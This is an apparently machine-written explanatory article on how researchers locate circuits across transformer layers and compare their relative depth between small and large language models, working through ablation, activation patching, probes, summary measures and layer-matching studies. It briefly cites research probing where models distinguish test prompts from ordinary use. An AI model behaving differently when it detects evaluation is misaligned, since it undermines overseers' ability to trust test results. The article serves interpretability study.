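# Does the depth of a circuit change with model size? Locating the same computation in small and large language models

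## Circuits, layers and the question of where a computation sits

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers in sequence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer what happens inside that stack. One of their main objects of study is the circuit, a small group of a model's components that together carry out one task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a drink. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that many of these studies used only toy or small models. Whether the circuit for the same task sits at the same place in a larger model remains unsettled. Some published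 results put it deeper (nearer the output), some earlier (nearer the input), and others at the same fraction of the stack.

### How a layer works

The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, its embedding, which has hundreds of numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every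 token in its vocabulary, and then turns those scores into probabilities.

A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions. A head calculates how much weight to give each earlier token, takes a weighted mix of the information at those positions and adds the result to the stream at the current one. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add up, so a researcher can remove one head without changing what the others in that layer do. The second part is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

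Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the standard layer in a form equivalent to this:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$ (counting from 0, so that $h_0$ is the embedding), $a_l$ is the summed output of the heads, $m_l$ is the output of the MLP block, and Norm is a rescaling step. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of research models that instead run attention and MLP in parallel, both starting from $h_l$. An MLP block in a Pythia model therefore cannot use the output of the heads in its own layer, which first becomes available in the next layer. This makes a layer a slightly different unit of depth in different model families, since a standard layer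 has room for two dependent steps and a Pythia layer has room for only one.

Depth matters because no component can use the output of a later layer, so a computation with several dependent steps needs several places in the stack. For example, a model that splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley" can continue the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D" with "urs" in two steps. One attention head first records at the position of "urs" that the previous token was "D". In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, uses that record to attend from the final "D" back to "urs" and raises the score of "urs". Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The chain of dependent steps sets a minimum depth, but in a deeper model, training can put the steps anywhere that preserves their order.

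### What a circuit is

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as the minimal subgraph of a model that is faithful to the whole model's behaviour on a given task. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges are the connections between them through the residual stream. A task consists of inputs, expected outputs and a score.

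The best-known example is indirect object identification. The prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", and the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) traced the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. In outline, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") use that information to steer attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes other heads, such as backup name movers, which normally do little but take over when researchers disable the regular ones.

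To test faithfulness, Tigges and colleagues run the model on the normal prompt but replace the activations (the intermediate values) on every edge outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is faithful. Circuits often include less than 5% of a model's edges, so the test often corrupts more than 95% of them. Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

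The 80% threshold is a choice, and a stricter one would bring in more components, possibly in other layers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest possible set. The boundary of a circuit is therefore somewhat unclear even within one model. A circuit also has no single location, because its components depend on one another across layers. The name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, which depend on the duplicate-token heads. Several formulas can reduce the resulting range of layers to one depth.

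### Three meanings of "where"

Researchers locate a computation in three main ways, and each measures something different.

Ablation means removing a component's output and measuring how much worse the model performs. In the drink example, a researcher could set the output of one name-mover head to zero and see how far the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrinks. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to use the head's average output over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. With either method, a large drop shows that the model depended on something from that head. That something may not be specific to the task, because ablation also removes any other information the head was carrying, such as the fact that the text is in English. Ablation can also understate a head's importance when backup heads compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda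 cite a measurement in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so only 30% was visible.

Activation patching is more selective because it swaps activations between two prompts that differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component, such as the MLP output of layer 5, with its saved value. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer gives a depth profile, which plots the effect against layer.

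The direction of the swap can change which layers appear to contain a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented two-layer circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If a researcher pastes activations from a prompt of random words into the normal run, replacing the activation of either the head or the neuron breaks the answer, so both look necessary. If the researcher instead pastes normal activations into the random-word run, only the neuron restores the answer, because its saved value already contains the head's contribution. The first experiment therefore locates the circuit in layers 0 and 1, while the second locates the same circuit in layer 1 alone.

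A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on the activations of one layer to predict some property of the input. For example, one could collect activations at the word "cabinet" in "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", train a probe at each layer to tell plural subjects from singular ones, and note which layer's probe is most accurate. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form the probe can use, but Tigges and colleagues warn that probes can capture features that play no part in the model's behaviour. Probes can also mislead about depth. Elhage and colleagues observe that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. A probe may therefore succeed at layers 10 and 30 by using information that layer 8 added, so the layer where probing works best need not be the layer that computed it.

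Probing and ablation can give different locations for a computation in the same model without either result being wrong, so a comparison across model sizes means little unless it uses the same method for every model.

### Three predictions for a larger model

Suppose the most important head for a task is in layer 6 of a 12-layer model, counting from 1. Its relative depth, the layer index divided by the number of layers, is 0.5. Where should we look for its counterpart in a 48-layer model?

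If the layer index is fixed, the computation is at layer 6 in the larger model too, at a relative depth of 0.125. This would make sense if the task takes a certain number of steps and the larger model performs them as early as possible, leaving 42 layers for work that the smaller model doesn't do.

Under the stretching hypothesis, the head moves to layer 24 and its relative depth stays at 0.5. The larger model would perform the same sequence of computations in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues contrast this with the possibility that deeper models use their extra layers for new, higher-order computations. Their comparison of two models favours stretching.

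The remaining possibility is that the relative depth shifts, for example to layer 36 (0.75) or layer 12 (0.25). A larger model might do more preparatory work before it turns to the task, which would push the circuit deeper. Or it might need fewer layers to get there, and *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports evidence that some larger models do on a relational reasoning task. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports a large shift in where probes best separate test prompts from ordinary use, from a relative depth of 0.96 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 0.021 in one with 14 billion.

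The word "earlier" can mislead because it can refer to a layer's index or to its position relative to the model's depth. A head that moves from layer 6 of 12 to layer 12 of 48 has more layers before it but sits earlier in relative terms. A head that stays at layer 6 also sits earlier in relative terms, so a finding reported only as "earlier in the larger model" fits two of the three hypotheses. A head that always has six layers after it would move to layer 42 and appear to shift deeper. Two models are rarely enough to distinguish these patterns.

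### Layer counts in three model families

Layer counts in real model families don't scale as neatly as a jump from 12 to 48. The table gives the counts for three families that recur in this research, taken from Biderman and colleagues, the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024). Model names give the approximate number of parameters, in millions (M) or billions (B). The last two columns are calculated from the layer counts. They show where the head from layer 6 of 12 would go under stretching, and its relative depth if it stayed in layer 6.

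| Model | Layers | Layer at relative depth 0.5 | Relative depth of layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 6 | 0.500 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 12 | 0.250 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.375 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 12 | 0.250 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 16 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 12 | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 14 | 0.214 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 18 | 0.167 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 14 | 0.214 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 24 | 0.125 |
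| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 32 | 0.094 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 40 | 0.075 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 13 | 0.231 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 21 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 23 | 0.130 |

Larger models do not always have more layers. Pythia 1B has fewer layers than Pythia 410M, and Qwen2.5 7B has as many as Qwen2.5 1.5B. A computation would sit at the same layer in both Qwen models whether its layer index stays fixed or stretches with the number of layers, so comparing them cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, though it could still reveal a shift unrelated to the number of layers. Gemma 2 27B has three times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B but only four more layers. Qwen2.5 14B and 72B are a much better test because they differ by 32 layers.

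Published layer counts also need checking. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Pythia 160M with 13 layers and Pythia 1.4B with 25, each one more than Biderman and colleagues give. Its counts probably include the embedding as a layer. One layer is about 8% of the depth of a 12-layer model and just over 1% of an 80-layer one, so an off-by-one error distorts relative depth more in the small model and can by itself create a modest apparent shift.

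### Why the answer matters

Pythia 160M has 144 attention heads and Qwen2.5 72B has 5,120. Tigges and colleagues note that the more accurate patching methods need more model runs as models get larger. Even with a faster approximation, they left the two largest Pythia models out of their circuit search because it would have taken too much computation. They found that models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters tended to solve the same task with the same algorithm and similar types of heads. This is encouraging for anyone who studies small models, but it doesn't show which layers of a large model hold those heads.

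If stretching holds, a researcher who has found a circuit at layer 6, halfway up a small model, can start at layer 40 of Qwen2.5 72B and search outwards. If the layer index stays fixed instead, the search should start at layer 6. Attaching a probe to monitor a model in use, or editing a component to change a behaviour, also requires picking a layer. A researcher who searches the wrong layers wastes computing time and, having found nothing, may conclude that the larger model has no such circuit.

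## How a circuit's depth is measured and compared between models

Researchers ablate or patch each layer in turn and measure the effect, which gives 12 numbers for a 12-layer model and 80 for an 80-layer model. To compare the two sets of numbers, they put them on a common scale and usually reduce each set to a single depth. The choices made in both steps can determine whether a circuit appears to be at a different depth in the two models.

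### From layer index to relative depth

With layers counted from 1 to $L$, the relative depth of layer $l$ is

$$r_l = \frac{l}{L}$$

Many tools number layers from 0, so dividing a layer's number by the total number of layers, $L$, puts the first layer at 0 and the last slightly short of 1. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) compare a 28-layer and a 36-layer model that read values off bar charts. They count from 0 but divide by $L-1$, so the last layer is at exactly 1. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) study the text encoder BERT and reserve layer 0 for the embedding, which makes the first transformer layer number 1. "Layer 8" can therefore mean either the eighth or the ninth transformer layer.

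The conventions can be applied to results from Venkatesh (2026), *Architecture, Not Scale*. Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time while three Pythia models did the indirect-object task, and recorded the layer of the head whose removal did the most damage. That head was in layers 8, 12 and 16, a shift the paper describes as "progressively deeper with scale". Venkatesh numbers layers from 0, since the top head in some of the paper's other models is in layer 0. The last three columns below are calculated from these figures.

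| Model | Layers | Top head's layer | Index / L | (Index + 1) / L | Index / (L − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The top head is deeper in larger models only when depth is measured by layer index. As a fraction of the stack, its depth is lower in the 1.4B model than in the 160M model and barely changes at larger sizes. The three conventions for calculating this fraction differ by up to 0.08 for the smallest model, but all show the same pattern.

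The drop from 0.67 to 0.50 is weak evidence of a shift towards the input, because it depends entirely on the 12-layer model. If that model's top head had been in layer 6 instead of layer 8, the fourth column would read 0.50 three times. Venkatesh also had to remove five heads from that model to cause 80% of the possible damage, so the top head's position leaves out much of the circuit.

One layer is 1/12 of a 12-layer model but only 1/80 of an 80-layer one, so small models also have a coarser depth scale. Suppose a computation would ideally sit 54% of the way up. The closest position in the 80-layer model is layer 43 (0.5375), but the closest positions in the 12-layer model are layer 6 (0.50) and layer 7 (0.58). A difference of 0.04 between these models could therefore come from rounding alone. Decimals can suggest more precision than the layers allow. *Representational Depth of Evaluation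 Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* reports peaks at 0.021 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.031 for Qwen2.5 32B, which are layer 1 of 48 and layer 2 of 64.

### The peak layer

An invented ten-layer model, with layers counted from 1, illustrates the rest of the arithmetic. The last row gives each layer's cumulative share, which is the fraction of the total effect in that layer and all earlier ones.

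| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Cumulative share | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

Writing $e_l$ for the effect at layer $l$, the peak layer is the one with the largest effect:

$$l_{\text{peak}} = \arg\max_l \, e_l$$

In the table, the effect peaks at layer 5, a relative depth of 0.5. Suppose repeating the experiment with different prompts changes only the effect at layer 8, from 5 to 6.1. The peak then moves to layer 8, a relative depth of 0.8. If the first profile came from a small model and the second from a large one, comparing only the peaks would show a shift of 30% of total depth, even though nine of the ten values are identical.

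Real profiles can be flat across many layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes a patching experiment that corrupted a prompt with noise and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. In each of two groups of layers, many layers could recover the answer ("Seattle") on their own, and the strength of the recovery fluctuated with no clear trend. Picking the best layer from such a group is close to arbitrary. The groups also widened roughly in proportion to the model's depth, so a deeper model has more layers that could score highest by chance.

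*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found something similar with probes that could draw on every layer at once. The weights they learned mostly formed smooth curves when sorted by layer, although the probes had no information about which layers were neighbours. Useful information seems to increase and decrease gradually across layers, so the peak is just one layer in a broad range with high weights.

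One remedy is to resample the prompts many times and report how often each layer ranks first. Niu and colleagues resample their questions 5,000 times to compute confidence intervals for average effects. They also resample whole charts, since questions about the same chart are not independent. Resampling the prompts in the ten-layer example would show whether layer 5 ranks first reliably or only on one set of prompts.

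### The onset layer

The onset layer is the first layer at which the effect reaches some threshold, often a fraction $\theta$ of the maximum:

$$l_{\text{onset}} = \min\{\, l : e_l \ge \theta \cdot \max_k e_k \,\}$$

With $\theta = 0.5$, the threshold in the example is 3 and the onset is layer 4. Raising the value at layer 8 to 6.1 moves the threshold to 3.05 but doesn't change the onset. The choice of $\theta$ matters more, since $\theta = 0.3$ puts the onset at layer 3 and $\theta = 0.9$ puts it at layer 5. The onset also doesn't describe what happens in later layers, so a profile that ends by layer 5 can have the same onset as one that continues to layer 10.

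With a fixed threshold, the measured onset also depends on the overall size of the effects. In the example, a cut-off of 2 puts the onset at layer 3. If every effect were half as large, perhaps because the model was less confident in its answers, the onset would move to layer 4 even though the shape of the profile was unchanged.

Estimated effects can also shrink from early to late layers. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) scored 16,384 features (learned directions in a model's activations) at each of eight layers by their estimated effect on the output. The score needed to enter the top 2% fell from 0.000227 at layer 1 to 0.0000113 at layer 23, a 20-fold drop. A cut-off chosen for layer 1 would miss many of the most important features at layer 23 and bias the measured depth towards early layers.

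*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) shows that the choice of measure can affect a comparison across model sizes. The study examines a transition partway through the stack, after which the layers mainly strengthen what is already in the residual stream. When the researchers located the transition from the direction of each layer's output relative to the stream, its relative depth stayed very stable across model sizes. It rose mildly in larger models when they used the predictions that can be read off at intermediate layers, with a half-maximum rule for one measure and a fixed cut-off of 0.3 for another.

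Some profiles start high and fall, so researchers need to measure where the effect fades rather than where it begins. Niu and colleagues replaced the internal states at one part of a chart, such as its legend, and measured how far this restored the original answer. The effect of patching the legend was strong in early layers and faded as the answer came to depend on states at other positions. They divided each curve by its value at layer 0 and recorded the half-life, the first layer at which the average fell to one half or less. Without that division, a strong effect that fades quickly can look similar to a weak one that lasts. They warn that the half-life isn't the exact layer at which the model performs a computation, since a local patch can lose its effect because the information has moved or changed form.

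### The centre of mass

The centre of mass uses the whole profile. It is the average layer index, with each layer weighted by its effect:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l \, e_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} e_l}$$

In the example, $c$ is 181/30, or 6.03, and the relative depth is 0.60. Raising the value at layer 8 to 6.1 makes $c$ 189.8/31.1, or 6.10, and the relative depth 0.61. This change moves the peak by three layers but the centre of mass by less than a tenth of a layer. Csordás and colleagues use this formula on Llama models under the name "depth score", and Tenney and colleagues call their version a centre of gravity.

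The centre of mass is stable, but it can fall on a layer that has no effect. If half the effect is in layer 2 and half in layer 10, the centre of mass is layer 6. A flat profile has its centre in the middle of the stack, whatever the size of the model. This is a serious problem for testing the stretching hypothesis, because two diffuse or noisy profiles will both give a relative depth near 0.5 and appear to confirm that the circuit stayed at the same relative depth.

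Tenney and colleagues found nearly flat profiles in the 24-layer BERT-large on tasks that involve how the meanings of words relate. Alongside each centre of gravity, they report how far the profile departs from a uniform one, which distinguishes a circuit concentrated in the middle layers from one spread across all layers.

The formula can also fail when effects are negative. Removing a component sometimes improves performance, as Venkatesh found with some control heads. Suppose a ten-layer model has an effect of −4 at layer 2, +5 at layer 4 and nothing elsewhere. The formula gives $(-8+20)/1 = 12$, two layers beyond the end of the model. Researchers can set negative effects to zero or take absolute values, but these are different measurements, so a comparison has to use the same one throughout.

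The result also depends on which quantity is used as the "effect". Tenney and colleagues applied the same kind of average to two quantities. The first was the set of weights learned by a probe trained on a weighted sum of all the layers. The second was the improvement from each new layer in a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. In BERT-large, the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20, while for many tasks the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7. They attribute the difference to easy examples, which a probe can often guess from shallow cues in the first few layers, while harder examples need many more layers. Both locations are valid, but a paper that used weights for a small model and improvements for a large one would find a large shift towards the input.

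*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) points out that learned weights also depend on the size of each layer's activations, because a layer with small activations needs a large weight to contribute as much as the others. In XLNet, the embedding layer has far smaller activations than the other layers. Earlier work had found that probes put heavy weight on that layer and concluded that XLNet relied on it, but the weight may have reflected the scale of the activations more than the information in them.

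### The cumulative share

The cumulative share keeps the shape that a single number throws away. For each layer, it is the fraction of the total effect found at or before that layer:

$$F(l) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{l} e_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} e_k}$$

In the example, $F$ passes one half at layer 6. Plotted against relative depth, a flat profile gives a straight diagonal line, a concentrated circuit gives one steep step, and a circuit in two places gives two steps with a level stretch between them. The curve also gives the centre of mass, which equals $L$ minus the sum of $F$ over the first $L-1$ layers. It does not show the overall strength of the effect, because every curve ends at 1. Negative effects can make the curve fall.

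Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, plot depth by counting the components in a circuit instead of adding up their effects. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using two fast approximations to activation patching, EAP-IG and RelP. On the same models and tasks, EAP-IG generally gave earlier circuits than RelP. On average, only 23% of the components that appeared in either version of a task's circuit appeared in both.

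The distribution across layers also depended on circuit size. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the curve shifted towards the early layers in every model, except for addition in the two Gemma 2 models, where the circuit was mostly in the last few layers. Larger circuits were more evenly distributed.

At the 10% setting, the Gemma circuits looked more evenly spread across layers than those of the other models, but this has a trivial explanation. They consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks (93.5% in one model and 98.5% in the other), and each layer has exactly one. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and 234 components, so a 10% circuit of about 23 components, almost all MLP blocks, must include one from nearly every layer. Qwen3 4B has 1,188 components, so its 10% circuits can include nearly all 36 MLP blocks and more than 80 attention heads. Keeping the same percentage of components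 in both models therefore compares a circuit made almost entirely of MLP blocks with one made mostly of heads, and their curves could differ even if every corresponding component were at the same relative depth.

Researchers can also compare two profiles directly, without a summary number. Niu and colleagues estimate each model's average curve at 101 evenly spaced relative depths, interpolating linearly between neighbouring layers, then correlate the two curves. A high correlation means that the curves rise and fall in similar places, though one may be much taller than the other. The interpolated points add no real resolution. Niu and colleagues also stress that two layers at the same relative depth need not perform the same computation.

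### Deciding which heads correspond

Every measure so far treats the circuit as a whole, so it can show a shift when no individual part has moved. Suppose a small model identifies the indirect object with a duplicate-token head at relative depth 0.25, an S-inhibition head at 0.6 and a name mover at 0.8, all with equal effects. The centre of mass is 0.55. A larger model has the same types of heads at the same relative depths, again with equal effects, but it has three name movers instead of one, which raises the centre of mass to 0.65. To distinguish this from real movement, a researcher has to compare the depths of the name movers in the two models, which requires deciding which heads in the larger model count as name movers.

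In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, an essay on what makes two circuits the same, Trott points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 2 is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is. The layer number does carry meaning, so one might look for a head's counterpart in another model the same fraction of the way through its layers.

*D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, a documentation page for a project that compares circuits in three sizes of GPT-2, proposes aligning heads by their role and layer fraction, with "the name mover heads at relative depth 0.6–0.8" as its example, and then checking that the aligned components perform the task about equally well. This can be a reasonable way to test whether a circuit recurs at all, but it is circular as a test of whether the circuit has moved, because relative depth is already used to match the heads.

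Suppose the name movers in a 48-layer model have shifted to layer 43, at relative depth 0.9. A search between 0.6 and 0.8 covers only layers 29 to 38. If it finds nothing, the overlap between the two circuits is low, and the project's scoring guide treats an overlap below 30% as a sign that the circuit is specific to one model size. If it finds other heads that help with the task, the researcher would conclude that the name movers had stayed in place. In both cases the search misses the shift, because the matching rule excludes layer 43.

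Trott separates the positional criterion from four others: what the circuit does, when it forms during training, how its parts relate to one another and to other components, and where it lies in the space of possible weights. A comparison of depth has to match circuits by the first of these, function, using a test that doesn't mention layers. A name mover, for example, should attend from the end of the prompt to the name that occurs only once, and should raise the score of whichever name it attends to. The researcher applies the test to every head in every layer of both models, using the same prompts, and waits until the matching is finished to look up the layers of the heads that passed. If no head in the larger model passes, that model has no known counterpart, so there is no depth to compare.

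The relations between heads can help without making the argument circular again, because they constrain the order of the heads but not their depth.

Trott searched four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, and scored each head by its average attention to that token. Trott is clear that this score measures which tokens a head attends to and doesn't establish what the head does, which would take an intervention such as ablation. The larger models contained heads with higher scores, so a fixed threshold could admit more heads in a large model than in a small one, and the extra heads might be in different layers.

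The experiment covers nine versions of each model, trained from different random starting points. The same design would also help when comparing depth, because it shows how much a head's layer varies between models of the same size. If the position of name movers varies by two layers between versions of a 12-layer model, a difference of 0.17 in relative depth between two sizes is no evidence of a shift.

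Ablation on a shared task is a weaker form of functional matching. Venkatesh's measure doesn't depend on a head's position, so the top heads could be in any layer. But removing either a name mover or an S-inhibition head can damage the answer, and the size of the damage doesn't identify which kind was removed. The top heads at layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B may therefore have different functions.

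## Whether layers at the same relative depth correspond across sizes

Researchers can compare whole layers without deciding which heads correspond. They run two models on the same text, record the residual stream after each layer, and find the layer of the large model that most resembles each layer of the small one. If computations stretch in proportion to the number of layers, the best matches should lie at equal relative depths. Several studies report roughly this pattern, but it is weaker evidence about circuits than about layers, because any one circuit contributes only a small part of the residual stream.

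### Predicting a large model's activations from a small one's

Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map (a matrix that turns the small model's activations into a prediction of the large model's). That comes to 1,344 maps, which took 80 GPU-days to train. They scored each map by its relative error:

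$$E_{lm} = \frac{\lVert h_l^{14B} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B}) \rVert_2}{\lVert h_l^{14B} \rVert_2}$$

Here $h_m^{1.5B}$ is the small model's residual stream at layer $m$, $h_l^{14B}$ is the large model's at layer $l$, and $f_{lm}$ is the map between them. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and a prediction of all zeros has an error of 1.

The method requires both models to use the same tokenizer, so that each position in the prompt holds the same text in both. Csordás and colleagues add that the models should be trained independently. If one had been distilled from the other (trained to imitate it), their layers might match only for that reason.

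Csordás and colleagues used the small model's activations to predict those of the 14B model. Errors were lowest between layers at equal relative depths, forming a diagonal across all 28 layers of the small model and all 48 of the larger one, although some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. They concluded that the larger model is more likely a stretched-out version of the smaller one. If the 14B model had used its 20 extra layers for new kinds of computation, those layers should have been hard to predict, and only about 28 of the 48 should have been predictable. If layers corresponded by index, the best matches would have paired layer 1 with layer 1 and so on up to layer 28.

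This result comes from one pair of models in one family. Csordás and colleagues chose the pair because both models fit on a single GPU and their layer counts differ by more than those of the Qwen 3 models that would also fit. They say the finding needs checking on other and deeper models. A good map also shows only that the small model's stream contains enough information to reconstruct the large model's, not that similar heads put the information there.

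### A change of role partway through the stack

Another way to compare models is to find a layer where the processing changes and see where it falls in each size. Csordás and colleagues found such a change in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Through much of the first half, each layer's output tended to point against the residual stream, which erases information. Around the middle, layers began to strengthen what was already in the stream instead. Their outputs also became much smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers.

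They then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less and had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens, but it affected the current token's prediction just as much. When they converted the residual stream into token probabilities at each layer, these probabilities started to approach the model's final output about halfway through the layers. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the current token's prediction.

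The transition was also near the middle in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, a 50-fold range in parameters, as stretching predicts. Qwen 3 8B and 14B behaved similarly, though the effect was less pronounced. Qwen 3 32B did not follow this pattern, so a larger model can be organised differently from smaller ones even within a family. Its early layers seemed to accumulate information independently of one another, and the model began to combine that information across tokens only at around layer 40.

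*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* put numbers on this landmark, which it calls the effective depth, for four sizes of Qwen2.5. Its direction-based measure and its two prediction-based ones work as follows:

- Direction: the layer where the average cosine similarity between the outputs and the stream changes from negative to positive.
- Divergence: the layer where the gap between the intermediate and final predictions, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), falls below half its maximum.
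- Overlap: the layer where the overlap between the intermediate and final top five tokens first exceeds 0.3.

The table gives GSM8K results for the instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions. Layer numbers start at 0, and the ratio in brackets is the layer number plus one, divided by the number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Direction | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 22 (0.82) | 23 (0.86) |
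| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 32 (0.69) | 41 (0.88) | 45 (0.96) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 58 (0.92) | 60 (0.95) |

The direction column is good evidence for stretching. As the models get deeper, the transition moves from layer 20 to layer 46, and its distance from the output grows from 7 layers in the smallest model to 17 in the largest. Its relative depth, however, stays between 0.69 and 0.75.

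The overlap column is much less useful. Only one to four layers remain after the threshold in each model, so a fixed distance from the output fits the numbers about as well as a fixed ratio. The mild rise in the two prediction-based measures is also hard to attribute to depth, because in this table it happens entirely between the 1.5B and 7B models, which have the same number of layers.

These measures are noisy. In the 1.5B instruct model, the direction ratio was 0.75 on GSM8K but 0.61 on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday language understanding. This gap is larger than the one between model sizes in the table. For a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the divergence ratio was 0.07 on GSM8K but 0.75 and 0.89 on the other two benchmarks. The study reports some instability in its measures. They are precise enough to rule out a fixed layer index for this landmark, but I wouldn't expect them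 to detect a shift of 0.05.

The position of the landmark also depended little on problem difficulty. If computations stayed at a fixed layer index, harder problems should take more steps and so reach later layers. Csordás and colleagues calculated their centre-of-mass measure, the depth score, for 20 questions at each difficulty level of the maths benchmark MATH and 20 at each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, which chains facts together. The score did not rise with difficulty in either. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* likewise found no consistent increase from HellaSwag to GSM8K to the competition problems of AIME 2024.

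These results suggest that a model spreads its work over a fixed share of its layers, whatever the problem. But the depth score averages over everything the layers do, so a few extra layers of task-specific work might barely change it. The pattern also doesn't hold for all transformers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, the models used more depth for later steps of a calculation.

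### Nearest neighbours in 24 models

Linear maps are expensive to train for every pair of layers. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, used a cheaper comparison that also works across families. They gave each model the same 2,048 web texts and recorded the activations at the last token. For each text, they found the 10 others with the most similar activations at a given layer. Two layers count as similar if they pick the same neighbours:

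$$M_k(f,g) = \frac{1}{k\,|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left| N_k(x,f) \cap N_k(x,g) \right|$$

Here $D$ is the set of texts, $f$ and $g$ are the two layers, and $N_k(x,f)$ is the set of $k$ nearest neighbours of text $x$ at layer $f$. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the layers share.

For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared 7 of their 10 neighbours. Two random sets of 10 would share about 0.05 on average. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared 6, but layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. The neighbours therefore change a lot across the layers of a model, and they change in a similar order in the two companies' models.

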